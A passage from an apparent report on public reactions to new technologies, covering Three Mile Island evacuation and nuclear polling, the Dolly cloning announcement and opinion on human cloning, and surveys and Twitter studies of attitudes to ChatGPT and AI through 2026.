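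People gained almost nothing by leaving, because the dose they avoided turned out to be tiny, and they spent money and lost some pay. Budnitz puts the net economic loss to people within 15 miles at $9 million. But no one knew the dose on Friday, and the officials in charge were hardly better informed than residents. Hendrie told his fellow commissioners that day that they were "operating almost totally in the blind". When Thornburgh asked him about pregnant women and small children, he answered that if they were his own family "I would get them out". NRC staff had recommended a general evacuation that morning, and residents who decided to leave after listening to the radio were no less rational than the staff.

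There was also a case for leaving early. Local emergency plans covered a radius of five miles, but during the weekend the NRC asked the state to prepare for 20 miles, an area with about 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison. Anyone who suspected that an evacuation order might come had good reason to leave before it did, and early departures would have reduced traffic for everyone else. Leaving cost a family a week's wages and protected it against a disaster whose probability the experts could not agree on. That is an ordinary sort of precaution, though some people will think it too expensive.

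Researchers found it hard to say how much the official response would have improved if the authorities had been clearer. Budnitz notes that the state never declared a formal emergency, which left the people responsible for public safety unsure who was supposed to do what.

### Distress and distrust near the plant

The President's Commission concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental distress. Its researchers used several sets of interviews with people living within 20 miles of the plant, and compared mothers of small children there with similar mothers in Wilkes-Barre, a Pennsylvania city far from the plant. Distress was highest among adults who lived within five miles or had pre-school children. Among teenagers, it was highest in those who lived close by, had very young brothers or sisters, or came from families that had left the area. The researchers estimated that the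 accident had caused severe demoralisation, a mixture of dread, helplessness and low spirits, in about a tenth of household heads.

Most residents recovered quickly, and by the summer demoralisation had fallen back to roughly the level expected in an ordinary population. Workers at the plant took longer to recover, especially those without supervisory jobs. Distress varied with the age of people's children and their distance from the plant in much the same way as evacuation did, but this does not show whether leaving relieved distress. Teenagers whose families left were more upset, but perhaps families that were more upset were more likely to leave.

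Months after the accident, many local people were no longer acutely distressed but still did not believe what the company or the government told them. In May 1982, three nearby counties held an advisory referendum on whether to restart Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next door. About two-thirds of voters said no. The NRC allowed it anyway, and Unit 1 restarted in 1985.

*Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island in 1985* (Prince-Embury and Rooney, 1995) reports that residents who stayed in the area had fewer psychological symptoms in 1989 than in 1985, but they also had less faith in experts, felt less in control and were more afraid of getting cancer. Prince-Embury and Rooney suggest that believing in emergency preparations may have helped residents adapt. However, the sample included only people who had stayed, so part of the improvement may have come from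 the most troubled residents moving away.

In 1980 the NRC began to require emergency plans for ten miles around each plant, twice the radius that Pennsylvania's counties had planned for. The utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors. The evacuation also became an argument in licensing disputes. On Long Island, opponents of the new Shoreham plant pointed to the shadow evacuation in Pennsylvania and said that far more people would evacuate than the plans allowed for. The county decided in 1983 that no evacuation could work, and Shoreham never went into commercial operation.

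### National opinion in the first ten months

People outside Pennsylvania experienced the accident as news rather than as an emergency. A review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, covers more than 40 national and state polls taken between April 1979 and January 1980. Almost everyone had heard of the accident. In one national poll, 41 percent were "deeply disturbed" by it, while 12 percent (22 percent in the East) said they were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety. Between half and three-quarters, depending on the question's wording, rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. Majorities consistently thought Metropolitan Edison had concealed the danger.

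Yet most people did not turn against nuclear power. The pollster Louis Harris had asked Americans for years whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants. Supporters led by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just afterwards. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, but in the autumn, when the President's Commission reported, two polls found more opponents than supporters. By January 1980 supporters led again, by 12 points.

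The review calls this longer-term reaction relatively mild, which is a fair description of January, but the accident did have an immediate effect. Supporters' lead over opponents fell by 25 points, which means that about one person in eight moved from support to opposition, or that a larger number moved in or out of the undecided group. About half of the loss remained nine months later.

Harris also asked how safe nuclear plants were, and the answers changed much less. The October figures below are calculated from the changes the review reports, and the last row is the remainder.

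| "How safe are nuclear power plants?" | October 1978 | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 26% | 21% |
| Somewhat safe | 38% | 46% |
| Not so safe | 28% | 30% |
| No answer | 8% | 3% |

The week after the worst reactor accident in American history, two-thirds of the public still called nuclear plants at least somewhat safe. This was slightly more than before, partly because fewer people declined to answer. Some people had also moved from "very" to "somewhat" safe, which does not show in the combined total. People who already liked nuclear power could say that the safety systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while people who disliked it could look at the same facts and say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

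Opinion had also begun to shift before the accident. In October 1978 a Harris poll found for the first time that a clear majority opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community, by 56 percent to 35. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question soon after the accident and got nearly the same result, which suggests that some of the people the accident might have alarmed were already alarmed.

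### Question wording and the growth of opposition

Answers about nuclear power, like those about international control of the atomic bomb, depended heavily on how the question was worded. The review compares twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, and finds that opposition could vary by 40 percentage points depending on the strength of the assurance. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had been answered, but only 21 to 26 percent would have disapproved of the government issuing more licences while insisting on better standards.

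These answers are compatible, because many people would accept nuclear power if somebody made it safe, and each question gave them different information about whether anybody had. Firm opinions were less common. In any one poll, only 15 to 20 percent wanted to shut every plant for good, and there were not many more strong supporters. When pollsters offered "haven't made up their mind yet" as an answer, about a third chose it. In a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 70 percent thought that safety systems could be perfected enough to prevent another such accident.

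Support of this kind could easily weaken, and it did. In 1994, the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled three decades of polls and found that opposition to new plants kept growing in the early 1980s until opponents clearly outnumbered supporters. This shift came before the far worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986.

The early review and the longer series are more consistent than they seem, because the review stops in January 1980. Between about 1977 and 1985, support was declining before the accident, dropped sharply in April 1979, partly recovered, and then declined again. Someone who looked only at the recovery would have thought the episode was nearly over.

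The later decline is harder to explain. The accident stayed in the news through the clean-up and the fight over Unit 1, and it had made official assurances less believable, which would matter a good deal to people whose support depended on them. But nuclear power was also becoming harder to justify economically. Builders overran their budgets, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and in 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on bonds it had sold to build reactors. Oil prices probably played a part too. The review found that most people preferred other sources of energy to nuclear power unless the alternative was expensive imported oil. That exception applied to many people in 1979, when the revolution in Iran had pushed up prices and drivers were queuing for petrol, but oil was cheap again by the mid-1980s.

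Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so public opinion after 1979 cannot explain the collapse in orders. Three Mile Island probably sped up a change in opinion that was already under way. The polls cannot show more exactly how much the accident contributed, because there was no comparable country where it went unreported to compare them with.

The antinuclear movement gained less support than it had hoped. Between 1978 and the summer of 1979, the share of Americans who felt neutral about it fell from 44 to 35 percent, but sympathy rose by only 4 points, and hostility rose too.

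### Opinion in other countries

In foreign polls collected in Resources, 97 percent of French respondents had heard of the accident, and 82 percent of West Germans said they had followed the reports closely. Among Canadians, 81 percent thought something similar could happen in their country.

Awareness of the accident affected opinion differently in different countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and hardly moved in Japan and West Germany. In France, opposition had been falling since 1977 and apparently kept falling after the accident, although 76 percent of the French called it serious or catastrophic. The polls used different questions at different intervals, so only the large differences between countries deserve much weight.

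Sweden also shows how much the response to the accident could depend on politics at the time. Its parties were already deeply divided over nuclear power, and the Social Democrats, who had resisted calls for a referendum, dropped their opposition within days of the accident. All three options in the March 1980 referendum involved eventually giving up nuclear power, and parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor. Later parliaments abandoned the deadline, and several of the reactors are still running.

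## Dolly the sheep, 1997: reactions to a cloned mammal

Dolly, a cloned sheep, was born in Scotland on 5 July 1996, and the public learned of her seven months later. Within days of the news, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters that cloning humans would be wrong, although nobody had done it and Dolly posed no danger to anyone.

### The announcement

Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult animal's cell. Griffin, in *Dolly*, explains how his colleagues at the Roslin Institute, a farm-animal research centre near Edinburgh, produced her. Ian Wilmut's team took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and grew them in the laboratory for several weeks. They removed the genetic material from unfertilised eggs and fused each egg with one of the cells, which gave the egg the ewe's genes. Of 277 such eggs, the team placed the 29 that seemed to develop normally in surrogate mothers,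 and one became a live lamb.

Most biologists had thought an adult mammal could not be cloned. As an embryo grows, its cells specialise into liver, nerve, skin and other types, and the usual view was that they could not go back. Experiments on frogs seemed to confirm this. According to *25th Anniversary of Cloning by Somatic-Cell Nuclear Transfer*, researchers had grown adult frogs from the gut cells of embryos, with a success rate of about 1 percent, but clones made from the cells of adult frogs never survived past the tadpole stage.

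A few specialists were less surprised. A researcher who had worked on cloning cattle writes in The Open University's *Dolly the sheep* that people in the field "had seen her coming". Roslin had already cloned two lambs from embryo cells. That work, published in March 1996, also drew some heated coverage, according to Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* (1997). Most of the public had forgotten it or never noticed it.

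The Roslin Institute kept Dolly secret while the scientists who cloned her wrote their paper, which the journal Nature was due to publish on Thursday 27 February 1997. Nature gave journalists advance notice on condition that they not report the story until the evening before publication. But the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, ran it on the front page on 23 February. Its science writer, Robin McKie, had not believed the science was possible when first tipped off, according to *British journalism's greatest ever scoops* (Wilson, 2012).

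### From a sheep to copied humans

In the third paragraph of the Observer's report, *Scientists clone adult sheep*, McKie (1997) wrote that the technique could be used on people, and mentioned Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* and *The Boys from Brazil*, a film about clones of Hitler. He added that human cloning was "now close to reality" but would be illegal in Britain. Griffin thought McKie had resisted a sensational approach, and his report was restrained compared with coverage in the following days. The Independent described a scenario in which a very rich person built a laboratory for "personal immortalisation". According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Born This Week*, the New York Times ran 17 articles about human cloning in two weeks.

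People already had images of human cloning to draw on when they heard about Dolly, just as Americans had Frankenstein when they heard about the atomic bomb. The novel *The Boys from Brazil* had appeared in 1976, and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had warned about human clones in *The Atlantic* in 1971. *The sheep that shook the world*, in The Independent, traces the idea of mass-producing people back further, to H. G. Wells.

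Roslin, its commercial partner PPL Therapeutics and their publicity agency answered more than 2,000 telephone calls in the first week and received 16 film crews. Griffin noticed that very few letters came from the public and concluded that ordinary people were "much more sanguine" than the press and enjoyed the stories as they might enjoy *The X-Files*. The small number of letters suggests that few people were upset enough to write to Roslin, but it is poor evidence of what the public thought. In polls taken that same week, people did not appear relaxed about human cloning.

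### The first polls

In February 1997, ABC News asked 1,122 Americans whether human cloning should be allowed if it became possible. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's record of the poll, 87 percent said no and 10 percent said yes. In a Gallup poll the same month, 87 percent said human cloning would be bad for humanity and 88 percent said it would be morally wrong. CNN/Time's *America* (1997) reports a third poll, of 1,005 adults, in which 93 percent called cloning humans a bad idea and 89 percent called it morally unacceptable. The share giving a negative answer differed by at most six points across these five questions from three pollsters, whereas opinion about nuclear power had shifted by tens of points with the wording of the question.

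People were more divided about cloning animals. In the CNN/Time poll, 66 percent thought cloning animals such as sheep was a bad idea, and 56 percent would not eat meat from a clone. Before asking about meat, interviewers described a clone as "an exact duplicate" of the original animal and said that researchers had not been able to use the techniques on humans, according to Faunalytics' *Time/CNN Poll On Dietary Choices And Cloned Animals, 1997*. So people who knew nothing about cloning learned from the pollster that it meant copying, and were prompted to think about humans before they answered.

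Time and CNN had also commissioned a poll in October 1993, after American researchers reported splitting human embryos in the laboratory. It reached 500 adults by telephone on a single day. Time's *Cloning* reported that 58 percent thought cloning was morally wrong and 63 percent thought it was against God's will. After Dolly, the corresponding figures were 89 and 74 percent. Both increases are too large to be sampling error, but people may not have become stricter. Many may have been judging a different act, since the 1993 news was about embryos of a few cells and the 1997 news was about duplicating a grown animal.

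### Moral rejection without fear

*Moral rejection* is the judgement that something should not be done, whether or not one is afraid of it. The CNN/Time poll also asked about fear, which makes it possible to roughly distinguish the two. The possibility of cloning humans scared 69 percent of respondents, while 89 percent found human cloning morally unacceptable. At least 20 percent must therefore have condemned it without being scared of it. The answers about cloning sheep also suggest moral rejection without fear, since few people can have felt threatened by a sheep.

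People's reasons for opposing human cloning are available only from four years later. In a Time/CNN poll of February 2001, summarised by Gallup, about a third of those who thought human cloning was a bad idea cited their religious beliefs. Another 22 percent said it interfered with individuality, and the same share feared it would be used for questionable purposes. Only 14 percent said the technology was very dangerous.

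People's reasons for objecting to cloning affect what could change their minds. Someone who objects because most cloned lambs died before or soon after birth might accept the technique once it was safe, but someone who thinks a child should not be made as a copy of another person has no reason to care about the success rate.

### Governments respond

The day after the Observer's story, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to review the legal and ethical issues within 90 days (Clinton, *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro on Cloning Technology*, 1997). A week or so later he barred federal money for cloning human beings. On 9 June he sent Congress a bill to prohibit any attempt to create a human being by the method that had produced Dolly. The commission had found that such an attempt would be "premature and unacceptably risky"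 (Human Genome News, *President's Bill Would Prohibit Human Cloning*, 1997). The commission's stated reason was safety, which worried the public less than the principle of cloning humans did. Twenty years later, the United States still had no federal law against human cloning.

The European Parliament's *Resolution on Cloning* (1997) followed on 12 March. It described human cloning as a violation of human rights that no society could tolerate, called for a worldwide ban, and warned against "sensationalist and alarmist information". In September, the *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, praised governments for responding rapidly to the "public uproar" over Dolly.

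Neither European text cited a survey, so neither is good evidence of how upset Europeans were. The politicians' opposition to human cloning also predated Dolly. In 1986 the Council of Europe's assembly had asked governments to forbid it, and the European Parliament had opposed the cloning of human embryos in 1989 and 1993. Opponents of cloning, like the rocket engineers after Sputnik, already had their proposals written.

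### Collective symbolic coping

In 2002, the social scientists Wolfgang Wagner, Nicole Kronberger and Franz Seifert proposed a general account of such episodes, based on the European debate about biotechnology. They called it *collective symbolic coping*, which is how a group makes sense of a new and possibly threatening technology by talking about it and finding images for it. Franks, Bangerter and Bauer (2013) set out its four stages in *Conspiracy theories as quasi-religious mentality*.

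In the first stage, awareness, the media turn an event into an issue that concerns the public. Then interpretations multiply, and people are unsure which to believe. In the third stage, one interpretation becomes dominant, which reduces the uncertainty even if that interpretation is scientifically wrong. Finally, the technology becomes a normal part of everyday knowledge and no longer seems threatening.

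Anchoring shaped much of the reaction in the middle stages. People who called Dolly a "copy" grouped her with photocopies and forgeries, and could conclude without any biology that a clone is worth less than the original, has no character of its own, and can be ordered in any number. Griffin complained of these ideas, that a clone would be less than human or would grow up with the same personality as the person copied. He offered identical twins as a different anchor, since they are clones of each other and nobody thinks that a twin lacks a personality or exists to supply spare parts. Elsewhere he compared cloning with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had shocked people in the 1970s and later became commonplace. Farmers could also compare it with artificial insemination, another way of spreading the genes of the best animals.

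The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys included a question designed to detect an image of this kind. It asked whether it was true that "ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes" but genetically modified ones do. All tomatoes contain genes, so someone who agrees probably thinks of genes as additives or contaminants that scientists put into food. In 1996 and 1999, only about a third of people in the European Union correctly rejected the statement. Two companion statements were that eating a genetically modified fruit could modify a person's own genes, as if by infection, and that genetically modified animals are always bigger than ordinary ones.

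Ignorance could also produce wrong answers, so the timing of the errors is stronger evidence. If people merely lacked information, a burst of news should have reduced the errors. But according to Franks and colleagues, Wagner and his colleagues found that belief in threatening or fantastic images was more common while a public was coping with biotechnology than before or afterwards. People who would once have said "don't know" had apparently picked up an image from the debate. However, all three statements are false, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out look like believers in the image. Each Eurobarometer also used a new sample of people, so the surveys cannot show any individual moving through the stages.

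Dolly fits the four stages only loosely. The public learned about her within a weekend. Different images of cloning hardly had a period of open competition, because the copied human appeared in the first newspaper story and stayed dominant. Most Americans did not hold the cruder version of that image, in which a clone shares the original's personality. In Time/CNN's *America* (2001), only 10 percent thought that the clone of a dead person would have the same personality, and 74 percent thought it would not. In the same poll, 90 percent opposed cloning humans, so a misunderstanding about copied personalities cannot explain most of the opposition, at least by 2001.

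### Opinion after 1997

The 2001 poll repeated several questions from the week of the announcement.

| Time/CNN polls | February 1997 | February 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning human beings is a bad idea | 93% | 90% |
| Cloning animals such as sheep is a bad idea | 66% | 67% |
| Cloning human beings is against God's will | 74% | 69% |
| Would clone themselves given the chance | 7% | 5% |

Griffin had expected views to change, as they had with IVF, but they changed very little. Lyons reports in *Americans Register Strong Feelings on Cloning Issue* that 88 percent of Americans thought human cloning morally wrong in May 2004, the same share as in 1997. By May 2016 the share was 81 percent, according to the Pew Research Center, and 60 percent still objected to cloning animals. By then, more than 40 countries had banned human cloning. In 2015 the European Parliament was still pressing for a stricter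 ban on farm-animal cloning than the European Commission had proposed, according to *EU lawmakers want full animal cloning ban* (2015).

People were more favorable to medical research that used related techniques, though they did not fully accept some of it. In therapeutic cloning, scientists hoped to grow cloned human embryos for a few days and harvest their stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. Britain allowed this under strict controls in 2001 while banning the cloning of babies, although the European Parliament had insisted in its *Resolution on human cloning* (2000) that there was no difference between the two. In the United States, Gallup found in May 2002 that most people opposed both kinds of cloning, but majorities supported medical research on embryonic stem cells and the cloning of organs for transplants. Gallup suspected that the word "cloning" itself alarmed people.

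Other polls on therapeutic cloning disagreed with one another. In 2001, 54 percent approved of cloning for medical research in a CBS News poll, but Beliefnet's *What's Religion Got to Do With It* (2001) reported that 60 percent opposed cloning a human embryo to produce treatments. The mention of an embryo probably explains much of the gap. Ohio State News' *As Stem Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed and Undecided* reports that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet reviewed more than 150 polls on stem cells and found that answers depended a good deal on the wording. Campaigners made use of this. The New Atlantis (2008) describes one coalition citing seven in ten Americans in favour of unrestricted public funding for embryonic stem cell research, while the Catholic bishops cited six in ten against any funding.

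### Moral panic or settled judgement

Some of the reaction in 1997 looks like a moral panic. Concern rose suddenly, nearly everyone shared it, and much of the press exaggerated how close human cloning was. The exaggeration also reached the public. In May 2002, CBS News found that 76 percent of Americans believed scientists could already clone a human being. Fourteen years later, researchers told Scientific American that human cloning was still unfeasible. Some politicians also acted hastily. When a fertility doctor announced in 2001 that he would soon clone a person, the parliament of Cyprus passed a ban 30 minutes after receiving the bill, according to CORDIS's *Parliament rejects move to ban human cloning*.

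The label "moral panic" suits much of the coverage, and perhaps the vote in Cyprus, better than it suits the polls. Moral panics pass fairly quickly, but public opposition to human cloning outlasted the news by two decades. There was also little sign of hostility toward the scientists, who mostly agreed with the public. Griffin called it "grossly unethical" to try the experiment on women, given how many of the lambs had died. The usual test of a moral panic is whether the reaction is out of proportion to the threat. That test is hard to apply to people who thought human cloning wrong in principle, since their objection did not depend on how likely it was.

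It is unclear whether the public's judgement against human cloning was well considered. People gave it within days and have had to give up nothing to keep it. Opinion on IVF softened after thousands of couples had children that way, but nobody has met a cloned person or been refused a treatment that required one. People were much less firm in their answers about stem cell research, which offered hope of treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's.

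## ChatGPT, 2022–23: use, curiosity and rising concern

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and let anyone try it for free. People could therefore judge it for themselves, unlike the atomic bomb, Sputnik, a damaged reactor or a cloned sheep. Over the following year, researchers found that comments about the chatbot were mostly neutral or favourable, while pollsters recorded growing concern about artificial intelligence in general.

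### A technology anyone could try

Specialists had less reason than the public to be surprised, because similar programs had been available for years. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in June 2020. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, followed in October 2021, and several programs that turn written descriptions into pictures came out in 2022. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) reports about 237,000 English-language tweets on GPT-3 in nearly three years, and 1.75 million on ChatGPT in its first four months. People who had followed GPT-3 already knew that a computer could write fluent paragraphs, but ChatGPT had a simple web page where people who knew nothing about programming could see it happen.

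Earlier image generators had attracted much less discussion than ChatGPT. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) suggest three reasons: more jobs involve writing than making pictures, AI text is harder for people to distinguish from human work than AI images are, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI made ChatGPT look more important. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

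Many users posted screenshots of their conversations, from which Miyazaki and colleagues extracted 93,623 requests. The largest groups included questions about Covid vaccines and requests for rap lyrics, translations, role-playing games and rhyming poems. The ten largest groups made up only about 5 percent of the total, so people evidently used the chatbot for many different things. Tweets about playful requests or help with work were mostly positive, while those about Covid or AI models were the least positive. Playful requests are probably overrepresented in the screenshots, since people tend to post what amuses them.

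Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,488 Swiss adults in July and August 2023 for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. About 96 percent had heard of ChatGPT, 45 percent had tried it, and 15 percent used it regularly. Awareness was lower in many other places. A University of Toronto survey of 21 countries that autumn found that 63 percent of people had heard of ChatGPT, ranging from 43 percent in Poland to 82 percent in India, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Although anyone could have formed an opinion of ChatGPT by using it, more than half of the Swiss respondents knew it only from what others said or wrote.

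### Two months of tweets

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users from the day of its release to 1 February 2023. They treated the release as a focusing event and asked who joined the discussion, when, and with what attitude. An OpenAI language model classified the tweets as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards ChatGPT. One of the researchers also labelled 500 tweets by hand, and the model's labels matched 87 percent of these.

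About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral and 31 percent positive, which leaves about 18 percent negative. Traffic fell in the second half of December and rose again in January, when Microsoft's investment and a paid version of ChatGPT were in the news. The tone became more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to more sceptical people joining the discussion, rather than to early enthusiasts changing their views.

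The researchers found that users who first tweeted about ChatGPT later were, on average, slightly less positive than those who started earlier. This supports the idea that new people joining the discussion changed its tone, but early users may also have become less positive. The researchers do not report comparing the same users' tweets from December and January, which would be needed to rule this out.

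Miyazaki and colleagues came closer to following individuals. They selected 3,000 users, 100 from each of 30 occupations, and examined their tweets with AI hashtags from the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool. More of these users tweeted about AI afterwards, but their average sentiment towards it did not change. This is consistent with people becoming more interested in AI without changing their opinion of it. However, the hashtags cover AI in general, and some users may have first mentioned an image generator rather than ChatGPT.

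The same researchers also found that average sentiment in a random sample of tweets with AI hashtags rose sharply in early 2023, just when discussion of ChatGPT itself was becoming more critical. They traced the rise to tweets about cryptocurrency. "Memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange, were among the words most typical of AI tweets after ChatGPT's release. Promoters had apparently attached a popular hashtag to their own products. Someone who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the public was warming to AI.

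### Occupation and national culture

Rauchfleisch and colleagues could infer an occupation for about 494,000 users from their profiles. They matched each occupation to O\*NET, an American database that rates how much skill in writing, programming, mathematics and other areas a job requires.

People in jobs that need more programming skill joined the discussion earlier. Each extra point of programming skill was associated with a rate of joining about 10 percent higher at any given moment, while each extra point of writing skill was associated with a rate about 3 percent lower. Each extra point of writing skill was also associated with about 10 percent lower odds that a tweet was positive rather than neutral. Mathematical skill had roughly the opposite association. Technical workers therefore joined earlier than writers and were more positive, but the clearest evidence that they were more positive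 comes from mathematical skill, not programming skill. These differences are modest, so there must have been many enthusiastic writers and sceptical programmers.

On 10 December 2022 a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors were among those who responded angrily. They questioned the book's ethics and artistic integrity and feared that such tools would make creative work less valued.

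Rauchfleisch and colleagues interpret the differences between occupations largely as economic self-interest, since programmers could expect the chatbot to help them and writers could expect it to compete with them. A comparison by Miyazaki and colleagues complicates this explanation. They compared sentiment in different occupations with existing estimates of how much AI could affect each one. The more exposed occupations were on the whole more positive, though they should have been more negative if people simply disliked whatever might replace them. The correlation was strong for one set of estimates (0.71) and weak for another (0.26).

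Illustrators were the exception. They were far more negative than any other occupation, and their main complaint was that companies had trained image generators on artists' work without permission. Illustrators who made this complaint may also have feared losing income. The tweets are not enough to distinguish these motives, and an illustrator could have both.

To study culture, Rauchfleisch and colleagues assigned users to countries and used scores devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. *Individualism* measures how much people are expected to look after themselves rather than rely on a group. *Uncertainty avoidance* measures discomfort with ambiguity, and *power distance* measures acceptance of unequal power.

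Users in more individualistic countries joined the discussion earlier but were more critical. If one country scored 50 points higher than another on Hofstede's individualism scale, which runs from roughly 0 to 100, the odds that a tweet from it was negative rather than neutral would be about a third higher. Users in countries with high uncertainty avoidance were a little less likely to be positive, but they were no more likely to be negative and no slower to join. Power distance made no detectable difference.

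The finding on individualism is the opposite of earlier results from the United States, where more individualistic people tended to view AI more favourably. Both may be right, because a difference between countries need not hold between people within one country. People who tweet in Nigeria or Pakistan, two of the countries that joined late, may also be less typical of their compatriots than people who tweet in Britain. In addition, only 83 percent of the country assignments seemed right in a detailed check of sampled profiles. The cultural results describe Twitter users, but they are weaker evidence about national publics than the polls are.

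### Dutch opinion during 2023

Unlike studies of Twitter posts, surveys can include people who would never have raised the subject themselves. Dubèl and colleagues recruited a Dutch panel in a first round of interviews and asked its members about ChatGPT in the next four, between January and October 2023. After removing careless respondents, they had 1,212 people in the first of these four rounds and 750 in the last.

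| Dutch panel, 2023 | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Expected direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

More than half the panel had heard of ChatGPT within about two months of its release. The later percentages are probably somewhat too high for the Dutch population, because some panel members dropped out and the rest were questioned repeatedly. The researchers also removed anyone who said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they had not, in case they had learned that answering "no" let them skip questions. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that reported awareness among the remaining members could only stay level or rise.

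Dubèl and colleagues report that people came to expect a smaller and slightly more positive impact on society over time. They could estimate this trend only from the spring onwards, because their statistical model takes each person's previous answer into account and so needs the January–February answers as a starting point. The averages in the table also move slightly in these directions between spring and autumn. From January to October, however, the average expected impact rose and its expected direction hardly changed.

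Before that, opinion had briefly become more negative. Between the first two of these rounds, people's rating of how good ChatGPT's effect on society would be fell by about a quarter of a point, while their rating of how large it would be rose by a third of a point. OpenAI's release of a more powerful model, GPT-4, on 14 March might have worried people, as might an international call for a moratorium on developing such systems. But the interviewers asked these questions only of people who had heard of ChatGPT, a group that grew from 56 to 73 percent of the sample. Those who had heard of it more recently may have been more worried from the start, in which case the average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

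The team compared these answers with the press coverage. The number of articles rose and then declined. Their overall tone stayed about the same, though the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones grew. People whose usual newspapers and news sites carried more about ChatGPT were more likely to learn of it. For someone who had not yet heard of it, the model's estimate of the chance of learning about it by the next round was 54 percent with high exposure and 45 percent with low. The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought.

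Perhaps people learned from the press that ChatGPT existed but formed their opinions elsewhere, for instance by using it. The finding would fit a technology that anyone could test, but it is weak evidence for that idea because the researchers measured exposure only roughly. They relied on the outlets people said they usually read, not the articles people had seen, and did not analyse the tone of television or social media.

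Dubèl and colleagues conclude that there was no moral panic in either the press or the public. Their results support this well, since concern did not keep rising and coverage did not become more hostile. But the public was slightly pessimistic. The average answer on whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse stayed just below the midpoint of 4. The researchers also allow that a panic might not have happened yet. Earlier moral panics about technology were often about children, and few children may have been using chatbots much in 2023.

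### Swiss attitudes to AI decisions

Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults about AI in January and February 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, and repeated the questions with a new sample in July and August 2023. A survey company weighted both samples to match the adult population by age, gender, education, language region and political orientation.

People rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to identify fake news, set an insurance premium, approve a loan, diagnose a patient, choose applicants for a job interview, stop a patient's therapy or release a prisoner. None of the questions was about chatbots. Before answering, people read a definition of AI as software that learns from data, with examples such as digital assistants and self-driving cars, and an instruction not to think of the machines in *Terminator*.

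| Average across the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The last row comes from a separate question about how much control people should keep. Most respondents still wanted humans and AI to work together, but that share fell from 72 to 67 percent, while the share who wanted no AI involvement grew.

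Firm rejection increased most. The combined share of the two "unacceptable" answers rose slightly less, by about 5 points, from 47 to 52 percent. Average acceptance fell significantly for at least four of the seven decisions. It hardly changed among people with university degrees but fell among those with less education. Among women, acceptance fell significantly for five of the decisions, and among men only for loans.

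Baumann and colleagues suggest two reasons why ChatGPT might have made people less willing to let software set an insurance premium. News about chatbots that invented facts or showed bias may have made people more aware of what could go wrong with AI. The share of Swiss news that mentioned AI roughly tripled during the boom. The public's idea of AI may also have changed, even though the questionnaire defined the term. Someone who thought in 2022 of a program that recommends books might have thought in 2023 of a chatbot that confidently states falsehoods, and found it more alarming to let AI decide on a patient's therapy. The survey cannot show which of these happened.

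### Concern in the United States and elsewhere

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The topline of its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series with interview dates.

| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
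|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In Pew Research Center's chart *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the whole increase took place between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, although the title suggests a gradual rise. The figure then stayed within 2 points for three years. ChatGPT had been out for two weeks when Pew interviewed people in December 2022, yet they were hardly more concerned than those interviewed a year earlier, so the release did not alarm Americans at once. Either the concern developed as more people heard of the chatbot, or it came from later events and from what others said about AI.

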